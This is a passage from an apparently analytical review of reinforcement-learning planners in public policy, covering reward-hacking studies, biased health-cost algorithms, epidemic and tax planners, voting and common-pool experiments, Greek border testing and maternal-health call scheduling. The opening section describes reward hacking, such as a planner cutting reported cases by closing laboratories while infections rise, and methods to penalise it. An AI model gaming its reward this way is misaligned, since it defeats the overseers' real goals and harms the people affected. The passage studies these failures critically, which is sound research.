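In most of the tests by Pan and colleagues, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, but this did not prevent the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues built their definition of reward hacking around this fact, using a *reference rule*, such as what officials do now, for comparison. A reward is a reasonable proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero in the situations that arise under the reference rule. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on such a proxy produces a rule that does worse on the true reward than the reference rule.

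Suppose an authority's records look like this:

| Type of week | Share of weeks under the reference rule | Reported cases | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal testing, few infections | 49% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Normal testing, many infections | 49% | 300 | 3,000 |
| Laboratories closed | 2% | 0 | 5,000 |

A planner that minimises reported cases closes the laboratories every week. Reported cases fall from an average of 196 to zero, while infections rise from an average of 2,060 to 5,000. This happens even though the correlation between reported cases and infections is 0.78, which most analysts would consider strong.

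The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to charge the planner for departing from the reference rule. It maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the proxy reward that rule $\pi$ earns and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference rule. The terms $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares of time that each combination of situation and decision takes up under the new rule and the reference rule. To calculate $\chi^2$, divide the new share by the old one for each combination, average these ratios over the new rule's time, and subtract one.

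In the example, $\lambda$ is about 64.4. Closing the laboratories every week reduces reported cases by 196, but $\chi^2$ is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, so the net score is 196 − 64.4 × √49 ≈ −255. A rule that kept infections low every week with normal testing would reduce reported cases by only 96, but its $\chi^2$ would be 1/0.49 − 1 ≈ 1.04. Its net score would be about 30, so the planner selects it instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any rule with a positive net score does better than the reference rule on the true reward. In this example, the proof guarantees about 400 fewer infections a week, and the actual reduction is 1,060.

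The guarantee holds only if the new rule avoids situations that never arose under the reference rule. It also requires an estimate of $r$, so somebody has to measure the true outcome for some past weeks.

The penalty applies to the situations a rule leads to because small changes in decisions can add up. In the insulin simulation, a planner that gave only slightly less insulin each time let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual blood sugar detected this drift, while a penalty on unusual doses barely did.

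The median true rewards over five training runs were as follows, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Simulation | Reference rule | Flawed reward, no penalty | Flawed reward, best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

With the best penalty, planners achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference rule in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 21% in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic reference rule imitated a mixture of real governments' strategies and simple hand-written ones. If a much better strategy is very different from these, a planner that has to stay close to them cannot find it.

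The "best penalty" is also hard to identify in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several types and strengths of penalty and reported the one that did best on the true reward, but an agency that could measure the true reward this well would not need a proxy. The choice matters because the type of penalty that gave −10.24 in the pandemic gave between −31 and −58 at its seven weakest settings, which is worse than no penalty. The version in the formula above was less sensitive to the setting, and when the researchers applied it to situations alone, ignoring decisions, it beat the reference rule at six of seven settings.

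Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this kind of tuning is infeasible in practice. Their planner instead prepares for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If $z$ is the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in the true reward is

$$r z-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-z^2)}$$

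In the laboratory example, this raises the guaranteed reduction in infections under the better rule from about 400 to about 500. In experiments that included the pandemic simulator, Liu and colleagues found that the new planners had better worst-case results than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method had undertrained the neural network that estimates how unusual each situation is, so planners still ended up in situations that rarely occur under the reference rule.

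One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures, and identifies the weights under which the planner would do worst. This shows officials where their reward is vulnerable. The method's advantage shrank when the true reward included measures that the designers had not listed, so it helps more with wrong weights than with missing measures.

People can sometimes recognise that a reward is missing a term when they see the effects. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a planner on a flawed reward and compare the results with those of a reference rule. An evaluator chooses the better of two simulated histories, and the program corrects the reward, mostly by lowering it for behaviour the evaluator disliked. In the pandemic simulator, where the flawed reward again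 ignored political cost, planners trained on the repaired reward beat the reference rule.

But the evaluator in these experiments was a program that based its answers on the true reward, with some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough judgements from human experts would have cost too much. A human evaluator would have to compare two epidemics, each lasting 192 simulated days, and judge how angry the public would be in each. Evaluators would also disagree, and the method does not determine whose preferences should count.

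### Health spending as a measure of need

The clearest case from working public services is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. It ranked patients by their predicted health costs. It did not use RL and did not learn from what happened to the patients it selected. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

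The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of enrolment would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 18% to 47%.

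Spending was a poor measure of need for one group from the start, but its reasonable correlation with illness across all patients hid the problem. Nobody had gamed the measure, so this is not an example of Goodhart's or Campbell's law. A penalty for departing from past practice would not have helped, because past practice had produced the unequal spending.

The developer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's health and financial regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to demand an investigation. The failure was unusually easy to correct because the hospital had diagnoses and test results to compare with spending. An RL planner rewarded for low spending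 might do more harm than a ranking program, which can only misdirect help, by learning to make care harder to get.

### What epidemic planners count as harm

The review by Bolshov and Chumachenko includes eleven planners that weigh illness against social or economic harm. Five of them measure that harm by how strict the restrictions are. The other six estimate economic or wider social costs, or lost movement between districts, but the review finds that few studies tie these estimates to real economic data.

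Strictness is easy to measure because the planner sets it. In the town that Kompella and colleagues simulated, the penalty for closing schools and hair salons is 35% of the penalty for the strictest stage. It is the same whether parents can work from home or lose their jobs, and whether or not the government pays their wages. A fixed penalty overstates the harm if households and firms learn to cope, and understates it if their savings run out.

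The choice of reward can also have effects that a minister might not expect, such as strict lockdowns when the reward emphasises the economy. Bolshov and Chumachenko describe a simulation by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) of 500 people over 50 days. The planner favoured strict lockdowns until infections were low, whether the reward emphasised health or the economy. It preferred minimal restrictions when the reward emphasised people's psychological state, and was fairly lenient when the reward balanced all three.

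Different rewards can produce different behaviour even when researchers agree on the goal. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2025), in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*, trained one simulated person to avoid infection while moving among others who did not learn. They compared five rewards, including a fixed bonus for each step without infection, a reward for keeping a distance from the nearest person, and one that treats other people, particularly infected ones, as forces pushing the learner away. Survival depended heavily on the reward, and the force-based reward did best.

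The fixed bonus is closest to the actual goal, but it gives the learner little indication of which way to move. The forces worked better, even though they are a proxy that a designer invented. A planner may therefore need one number for training and another for judging the results. The learner also took every available precaution under all the effective rewards. This is unsurprising when the aim is to avoid infection, and it is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

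Changing how researchers judge the results can reintroduce the same mistakes. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* argues that average reward is inadequate for comparing planners and instead ranks them on five measures. These include how often test runs end in the best state, as defined by experts, and how many different situations the planner visited during training. In a simulated epidemic with plenty of good masks, the top-ranked planner reached the best state in 35% of test runs. The runner-up reached it in 100% and also had the highest average and median rewards. It ranked lower mainly because it had visited 11% of possible situations in training, compared with the winner's 29%. A health authority would surely choose the runner-up. The composite ranking is itself a proxy with the wrong weights, and readers can see this only because the paper reports all five measures separately.

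### Letting politicians choose the trade-off

Researchers can avoid choosing the weights by training many planners, each with different weights, and showing politicians the results. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of rules for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Bolshov and Chumachenko describe a planner by Wan, Zhang and Song (2021) that presents officials with a frontier of infections against economic losses for COVID-19 in six Chinese cities. Zheng and colleagues scored tax schedules by multiplying equality by productivity. Plotting the two on separate axes would show a finance minister how much of one they were giving up for the other.

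This largely solves the problem of wrong weights. Elected officials make the value judgement, and voters can see what they chose. It also shows when the judgement hardly matters, for instance if a small extra cost would prevent most of the deaths.

The usual way of drawing a frontier can leave out good compromises, however. Suppose there are three possible rules:

| Rule | Deaths | Economic cost |
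|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | €10 billion |
| Moderate | 600 | €6 billion |
| Loose | 1,000 | €1 billion |

The strict, moderate and loose rules are all on the frontier. But a planner that minimises a weighted sum of cost and deaths ranks the moderate rule above the strict one only if the weight on each death is less than €8 million, and above the loose one only if it is more than €12.5 million. No weight satisfies both conditions, so researchers can't find the moderate rule by trying different weights. A government that can afford only €7 billion would want to know about the moderate rule. Researchers can find such rules by setting a limit on cost and minimising deaths within it.

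A frontier also becomes harder to use as designers add objectives. Ten settings for a single trade-off require ten planners, but ten settings for each of five trade-offs require 100,000, and the resulting chart would have six axes, too many to read. Some designers let a formula set the weights instead. In the planner by Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025) for four Chinese cities, which Bolshov and Chumachenko also review, the weights on hospital strain and lost movement shift automatically with the data. Bolshov and Chumachenko count this as an aid to explanation, since officials can see which objective currently dominates. But the formula again prevents officials from choosing the weights, which is a value judgement.

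Broken measures are a more serious problem because they affect every point on the chart. If the planner can lower reported cases by closing laboratories, every rule on a frontier of reported cases against economic cost may do so to some degree, and politicians can't avoid this by choosing a different rule. They would need an independent check on the measure, such as testing a random sample of the population regardless of what the planner decides.

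Leaving out an objective can make the wrong rule look like the obvious choice. In the pandemic experiment by Pan and colleagues, the larger planner kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it did worse once political cost was included. Officials looking at a chart of only the first two measures would have thought it excellent and had no reason to suspect a problem.

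## Experiments in which people live under the planner's rules

In the simulations described so far, the taxpayers, patients and households who respond to the planner are software. A few research teams have instead paid people to play short economic games under rules that a planner designed. The players bring their own preferences and habits, so researchers don't have to assume them. Researchers can also randomly assign players to different rules, which removes the confounding found in historical records.

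### Tax schedules for online workers

For an early version of the AI Economist study, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After practice games without tax information, participants played in groups of four under four systems in random order: no taxes, the American federal schedule, the Saez tax and a schedule that the planner had learned. Sessions lasted about half an hour, and participants earned $11.26 on average, including a bonus that depended on their results.

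The researchers had to simplify the economy of wood, stone and houses. Each game lasted five minutes, with ten tax years of 30 seconds each. People earned much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They also used a fixed tax schedule, which they called "Camelback" after its shape, instead of a planner that changed the rates every year.

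The biggest change was that the researchers removed trading, because they could not design a trading screen that people found usable enough. The games therefore could not show whether taxing skilled builders also lowers their suppliers' incomes, as it did in the simulation.

The Camelback tax schedule did significantly better than no taxes on equality multiplied by productivity, but only about as well as the Saez and American schedules. It beat all three on the weighted sum of utilities, which favours the poorest players. Salesforce, which ran the study, called the schedule's performance with people "surprising and encouraging".

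The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The two results come from different batches of games. In the first batch, the statistical test treated each participant as a separate observation, although everyone in a game shares the same equality and productivity. One game could therefore count up to four times, which makes chance differences look significant. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players' total income was below 1,000 coins. They attributed the low incomes to lost connections and players who never moved, but players who gave up because of a tax would have looked much the same in the data. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's creators, describes the results as "somewhat equivocal".

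In the games, people behaved in ways that the simulated workers had not learned. They built houses to block other players from the wood and stone, or trapped them in corners, and productivity varied widely as a result. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this behaviour, since a player who cannot buy materials has more reason to hoard them.

### A rule trained to win votes

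The AI Economist's planner was tested on real people only after training. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) started with human data and trained a planner to design a rule that people would vote for.

The game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same smaller amount or, in some games, also 10. Everyone decides how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 coins back, so each player ends up with the most coins by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

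The planner competed against three rules. The "strict egalitarian" rule divides the fund equally. The "libertarian" rule returns each player's own contribution plus the 60% growth. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everybody contributes 2, so the fund grows from 8 to 12.8. The first two rules pay everyone 3.2. The third pays 0.8 to the rich player, who gave a fifth of their coins, and 4 to each of the others, who gave all of theirs.

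Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in about 4,000 earlier records. They also needed a model of voting. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their total payout divided by the number of coins they received each round. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are these ratios under two rules, a simulated player votes for rule A with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(q_A-q_B)}}$$

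One extra coin over the whole game raises this probability from 50% to 67% for a player who receives 2 coins a round, but only to 53% for a player who receives 10. A planner that maximises votes therefore has a strong incentive to pay poorer players, who are also the majority.

The planner learned a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. New players then tried this rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again for money. They were not told that a machine had designed either rule.

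| Rival rule | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule from a planner trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The vote was closest between the planner's rule and the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had proposed without machine learning. When endowments were most unequal, the planner's rule received 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from a tie.

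The fourth row tests the assumption, common in simulated economies, that people maximise their own earnings. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner in the same way, but with simulated players that behaved like this. When endowments were unequal, this planner paid mostly the three poorer players. With real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poor. When endowments were equal, the two planners' rules were about equally popular. Assuming self-interest was therefore adequate when endowments were equal but led to a worse rule when they were unequal, and only the trials with real players revealed this. However, a self-interested player who gets almost nothing back should also stop contributing, so part of the problem may be how the simulated players learned.

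The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant than the planner to give the rich player very little, and they gave poorer players too little reward for contributing generously. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fairness. But the planner had practised on about five million simulated games, and an hour's practice gives people much less expertise than an experienced finance official has.

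### Sharing a common pool

In the voting experiment, the fund started afresh every round. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead studied a resource that people can use up, such as a fishery, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Their four experiments and the training data involved 4,952 people.

A pool starts with 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, a manager distributes units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If everyone keeps 29%, the pool refills and the group can keep about 57 units every round. Any one player can earn more by keeping more while the others refill the pool.

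The planner's reward was the total number of units that players kept over the game. In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule:

| Rule for distributing units | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Planner | 65% | 36% |

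Under equal shares, people kept too much and the pool ran out. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, and often only one player remained. Players earned about 150% more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the other rules. The Gini index of their earnings was just over 0.2 under the planner, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The planner kept all four players active in only about two more games than the half-and-half rule did, so its main advantage over that rule was higher earnings.

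The planner typically gave nothing for one to five rounds to players who returned too little, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues turned the second pattern into a rule that anyone can read. It distributes a fraction $w$ of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

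and $R$ is the number of units in the pool. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units about a third is shared equally, and at 180 only a tenth.

This rule produced about as much income as the planner in the second experiment, with less inequality. The researchers then trained a new planner on more human data. It produced somewhat more income than the simple rule, again with more inequality, but players preferred the simple rule because they found it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was lopsided, since the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told the other players only what the planner was designed to achieve. Even so, a government might get most of a planner's benefit by studying its behaviour and writing an ordinary rule.

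The last experiment tested whether the effect wears off. The same groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule. If the planner's rule worked only because it confused people, earnings under it would probably have fallen, although three games give people little time to find a weakness.

### People who know they are training the planner

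The imitation players in the common-pool study accurately predicted how groups of real people would fare under the planner and under the simple rule, even though their training data contained no games played under the simple rule. The researchers made these predictions before people played, so there is better evidence for the imitation players than for most simulators in economics or epidemiology.

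A model that accurately predicts how people behave under one new rule may not do so under the next. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the paradox that researchers need good models of people to design a rule, but need people's responses to that rule to build good models. This is close to the Lucas critique. They add that models trained to imitate people miss sudden collective shifts, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had one.

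One remedy is to start with a random rule, record how people play and vote, train a new rule on simulated players that imitate them, and repeat the cycle with new participants. After about seven rounds, this produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by humans. The method worked in a game where participants had no reason to mislead the researchers.

Real taxpayers would have a reason to mislead the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a rule "may attempt to sway the final policy". Suppose a government tests a higher business tax for a year and uses the results to train its planner. A large firm could postpone profitable investments, at a cost of €1 million, so that the planner learns that higher taxes drive investment away. If the resulting lower rate saves the firm €300,000 a year, the pretence pays for itself in under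 four years. A model trained to imitate the firm would reproduce this behaviour but wrongly predict what the firm would do once the rule was permanent. None of these experiments tested this risk, because none gave players a stake in the next rule.

### Outside the game

Small stakes and short time periods also limit what the experiments can show about ordinary behaviour. Players in the voting experiment earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. In the common-pool game, a unit was worth 0.8 pence, so a sustainable share over 40 rounds came to about £4.60. People wouldn't hire an accountant or move abroad to protect such small sums, and a 30-second tax year is too short to show how taxes affect decisions about careers or having children.

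The voting experiment also gave the planner information that no tax authority has. The planner's rule depends on the fraction of their coins that people contribute, and the program had an exact count of everyone's coins. In the earlier example, a rich player who could pass off 10 coins as 2 would seem to have contributed everything, and their payout under the liberal egalitarian rule would rise from 0.8 to 3.2. Players in the experiment could not hide coins, lobby the planner or agree on a joint strategy.

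Participants also could not usefully protest by leaving, because Koster, Pîslar and colleagues excluded games in which someone dropped out, about 10% of the total. Most of these people may have lost their connection or become impatient, but a government needs to count anyone a rule drives away.

Groups of four also differ from a country, where most people never deal with one another directly. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a planner can sustain cooperation when people share resources only with their neighbours and some have more neighbours than others.

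If participants vote on the rules, researchers don't have to choose a social welfare function, but votes are still a proxy. A person who has played ten rounds under each rule can judge how those rounds felt but not what the rule would do over a decade. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", though they consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the rich. They also say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt.

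The rich player had some protection, because the others lost money when that player stopped contributing. A minority with little to contribute would not have this protection. Everyone in the game could afford to put in half of their coins, so withholding money from players who didn't was a penalty for selfishness. In a real welfare system, the same rule would also cut off people who contribute little because they are ill or caring for a relative, and a majority might still vote for it.

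## Field trials and live use in health and welfare

The players in these games risked at most a few pounds. Learning systems have also made decisions about people who had more at stake, allocating virus tests, calls from health workers and cash for jobseekers. Most of these systems were bandit algorithms that chose among thousands of people instead of setting one rule for a whole country.

### Border tests in Greece

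In the summer of 2020, Greece let tourists back in but could test fewer than one in five arrivals for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a program called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Eva is the border system that Henderson and colleagues cite. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how it worked.

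Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped travellers into types by country, and made a region a separate type when recent tests showed it was riskier than the rest of its country. The program also looked for differences by age and gender but never found any, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

Only about two in 1,000 travellers were infected, so the raw results for a small country were mostly noise. If 100 travellers produce one positive test, the raw rate is 1%, which is five times the average but could easily be due to chance. Eva therefore pulled each estimate towards the rate for similar countries:

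$$\hat p = \frac{\alpha+\text{positive tests}}{\alpha+\beta+\text{tests}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ summarise the results from those countries. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 499, the estimate for the small country is 2/600, or 0.33%. With 100 positives in 10,000 tests, the estimate would be 0.96%, because a large sample outweighs the average. The program ignored results more than 16 days old.

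Eva then gave each type a score, called a Gittins index, that rose with the estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty about it. If the program had tested only the types with the highest known rates, it would have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak. The designers adjusted Eva so that every type with enough arrivals got about 500 tests every two weeks, roughly the number needed to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

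Laboratories took up to two days to return results, while Eva had to allocate about 5,300 tests a day. An ordinary bandit would have kept allocating tests to the type with the highest score, because that score could not change until results came back. Eva instead treated each allocated test as if it had already returned an average result. This left the type's estimated infection rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, which lowered its score so that other types were tested too.

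Bastani and colleagues estimate how many infected travellers Greece would have found by choosing whom to test in other ways:

| Alternative to Eva | Infections Eva found for each one found by the alternative, August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Targeting by cases per head in the country of origin | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Targeting by deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
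| Targeting by share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The gains shrank in October because arrivals fell and Greece could test 31% of them, up from 18%. Choosing whom to test matters less when a country can test a larger share of arrivals.

Greece did not run these alternatives alongside Eva, so their results were estimated using off-policy evaluation. Suppose a low-risk country sends 800 travellers and a high-risk one sends 200. Eva tests 100 from each, or 12.5% of the first group and 50% of the second, and finds one infection in the first and four in the second. Random testing with the same 200 tests would reach 20% of each group. Weighting each infection by the random testing rate divided by Eva's rate gives an estimate for random testing of 1 × 0.2/0.125 + 4 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.2 infections, compared with Eva's five.

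The same reweighting gave the wrong answer in the lockdown example because officials acted on information that nobody recorded. At the Greek border, a program used recorded data to choose travellers for testing and picked at random within each type, so the researchers could calculate each traveller's chance of being tested. Border agents chose only 0.6% of arrivals at their own discretion, and the analysis excludes them. The Greek estimates are therefore much more credible than those for the AI Clinician.

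These figures do not show how much of the gain came from the bandit method. Random testing uses no data, and the other three alternatives use official data on each country's general population, which turned out to be almost useless for predicting which countries' travellers were high-risk. A simpler program that used Eva's own test results but was not designed to explore might have done nearly as well. Exploration sent about 40% of tests to travellers whom such a program would not have tested, which lowered the average estimated infection rate among those tested by about 20%. The benefit of noticing outbreaks early is harder to measure. The figures also do not show how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece.

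Greek officials let Eva allocate tests by itself, but they kept control over which countries to "grey-list". Travellers from a grey-listed country had to show a negative test before they came, which cut travel from there by about 39%. Eva suggested candidates, and officials chose ten over the summer. Bastani and colleagues report that the officials preferred to keep some flexibility instead of committing to a fixed trade-off between infections and tourism. The researchers estimate that early grey-listing in the peak season kept out a number of infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva detected.

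### Which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can telephone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on SAHELI, a system that chooses whom to call each week.

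SAHELI treats the problem as a *restless bandit*, in which, unlike in an ordinary bandit, an option can change state even when nobody chooses it. Here each woman is an option, and she may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls her. Each week, the program records her state as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The reward is one point for each engaging woman.

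Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible, so SAHELI gives each woman a separate score, the *Whittle index*. Imagine that the programme received a bonus for every week in which it left a woman alone. Her index is the smallest bonus at which not calling her would be as good as calling her. For a woman who is not listening, and assuming that calls make no difference to women who already are, the index is

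$$W=\frac{\gamma\,(q-p_0)}{1-\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance that she listens next week without a call, $q$ is the chance if she gets one, and $p_1$ is the chance that she keeps listening once she has started. The top line measures how much a call helps next week, and the bottom line adjusts for how long the effect lasts. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, four women who are not listening might have these scores:

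| Woman | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week after a call | Keeps listening once started | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1.29 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.55 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.12 |
| D | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |

A health worker who can call only one of the women should choose A. B is more likely to respond to a call but would soon stop listening again, and C will probably start listening without one. D is the most likely to stay silent, perhaps because she has lost her phone, so a program that ranked women by their risk of dropping out would waste the call on her.

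Nobody knows these percentages, so SAHELI predicts them from what women report when they enrol, such as age, education, income and whose phone they use, and from how similar women behaved in the past. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) notes that ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers tested for unfairness using education and income instead.

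Aditya Mate and colleagues ran the first randomised trial in 2021 and reported it the same year in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. One group got calls chosen by the bandit, one got calls in turn, and one got none. They counted how many weeks of listening each group lost compared with its starting level.

The bandit group lost 32% fewer weeks than the group without calls, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if calls had no effect. Calling women in turn reduced the loss by only 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two groups that got calls isolates the value of the algorithm. The bandit group lost 28% fewer weeks than the group called in turn, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the algorithm made no difference. This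 evidence is encouraging but does not meet the usual 5% standard.

The percentages also make the effect sound larger than it was. Compared with no calls, the bandit added about 0.08 weeks of listening per woman in the group, or one extra week for every 12 women.

A second trial tested a different way of training the predictions. In the first method, the model is trained to predict every woman's behaviour as accurately as possible, and the indices are then calculated from its predictions. *Decision-focused learning* instead adjusts the predictions to improve the estimated results of the calls they lead to. Errors about women who would not be called anyway don't affect these results, so training can focus on women near the cut-off for a call. The researchers assigned 3,000 women to each method and 3,000 to a group without calls. Health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks in each method's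 group.

The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening. The new method prevented 560 of these losses (about 31%) and the older method 181 (10%). The new method took about three calls to gain one extra week of listening, compared with ten for the older one. Verma and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two methods.

The older method improved on making no calls by 32% in the first trial but only 10% in the second. An agency that planned around the first result would have overestimated the benefit in the second. The trials involved different women, training data and numbers of calls, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

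ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues say that it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. Each week SAHELI sends health workers a list of women to call, and the workers handle the conversations. Later versions were trained partly on the results of earlier ones. According to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023), a study in January 2022 used training data from the 2021 trial, and one in May 2022 used data from January. This keeps the predictions current, but a program trained mainly on data from women whom an earlier version selected would have little data on how others respond to a call. The 2021 trial included women called in turn, whose responses are useful for checking the predictions.

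### Did listening improve health?

Listening to the calls is only a proxy for health. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports a further study of whether the calls changed what women did. Verma and colleagues give the main results. The researchers randomly divided 34,453 women into a group that could get calls and a control group. In the control group, the program selected women in the same way, but nobody called them. Three months after the expected date of birth, interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in asked the selected women in both groups about their health.

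| Question | Control score | Score after calls | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets? | 23.4% | 28.3% | 9.8% |
| Still taking calcium tablets? | 24.4% | 30.6% | 4.1% |
| What did the baby weigh at birth? | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.8% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that about one in 16 of the women called took calcium when they otherwise would not have. That would be a worthwhile result for such a cheap intervention. But interviewers completed interviews with only 1,554 of the 3,024 women they tried to reach. The women also reported their own calcium use, and a woman who remembers a friendly call from a health worker may want to give the answer the worker would have liked. The interviews covered other health topics too, and the more questions researchers ask, the more likely a few are to show a difference by chance.

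The question about birth weight has the strongest statistical result, but it is hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers are keeping track of their baby's health. However, the scoring counts an answer as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, so a mother who accurately remembers a weight of 2.2 kilograms would get no point. The score seems to measure the babies' actual or reported weights more than what mothers knew.

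The study tests whether a call helps the women whom SAHELI selects. It has no comparison group of women selected for calls by another method, so it cannot show that the algorithm's choices improved health more than calling women in turn would have. It also cannot separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the call, since a health worker may have mentioned iron tablets during the call.

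### Experiments that adapt as they run

A conventional trial gives each option to a fixed share of participants, even after one option has begun to look worse. A bandit moves people towards the better options, but then collects little data on the rest. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, designed a compromise for a government that wants to run an experiment in several waves and then adopt the best option. Their method, *exploration sampling*, sets the share of the next wave that gets option $d$ as

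$$q_d=\frac{p_d\,(1-p_d)}{\sum_j p_j\,(1-p_j)}$$

where $p_d$ is the current probability that option $d$ is the best. Suppose three options have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, would give them to 70%, 20% and 10% of the next wave. Exploration sampling gives them to 46%, 35% and 20%, because the experiment needs to find out whether the leader really beats its closest rival. Kasy and Sautmann applied the method to six ways of recruiting farmers for an advice service in India, which showed that an agency can run such an experiment in practice.

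In Jordan, the participants' own welfare was the main aim. Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, worked with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, to help 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians look for jobs. Each person got 65 Jordanian dinars (about $92), information about interviews and employment rights, help with planning their search, or, in the control group, only a leaflet and a token payment. The algorithm sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience. For each group, the chance of getting option $d$ was

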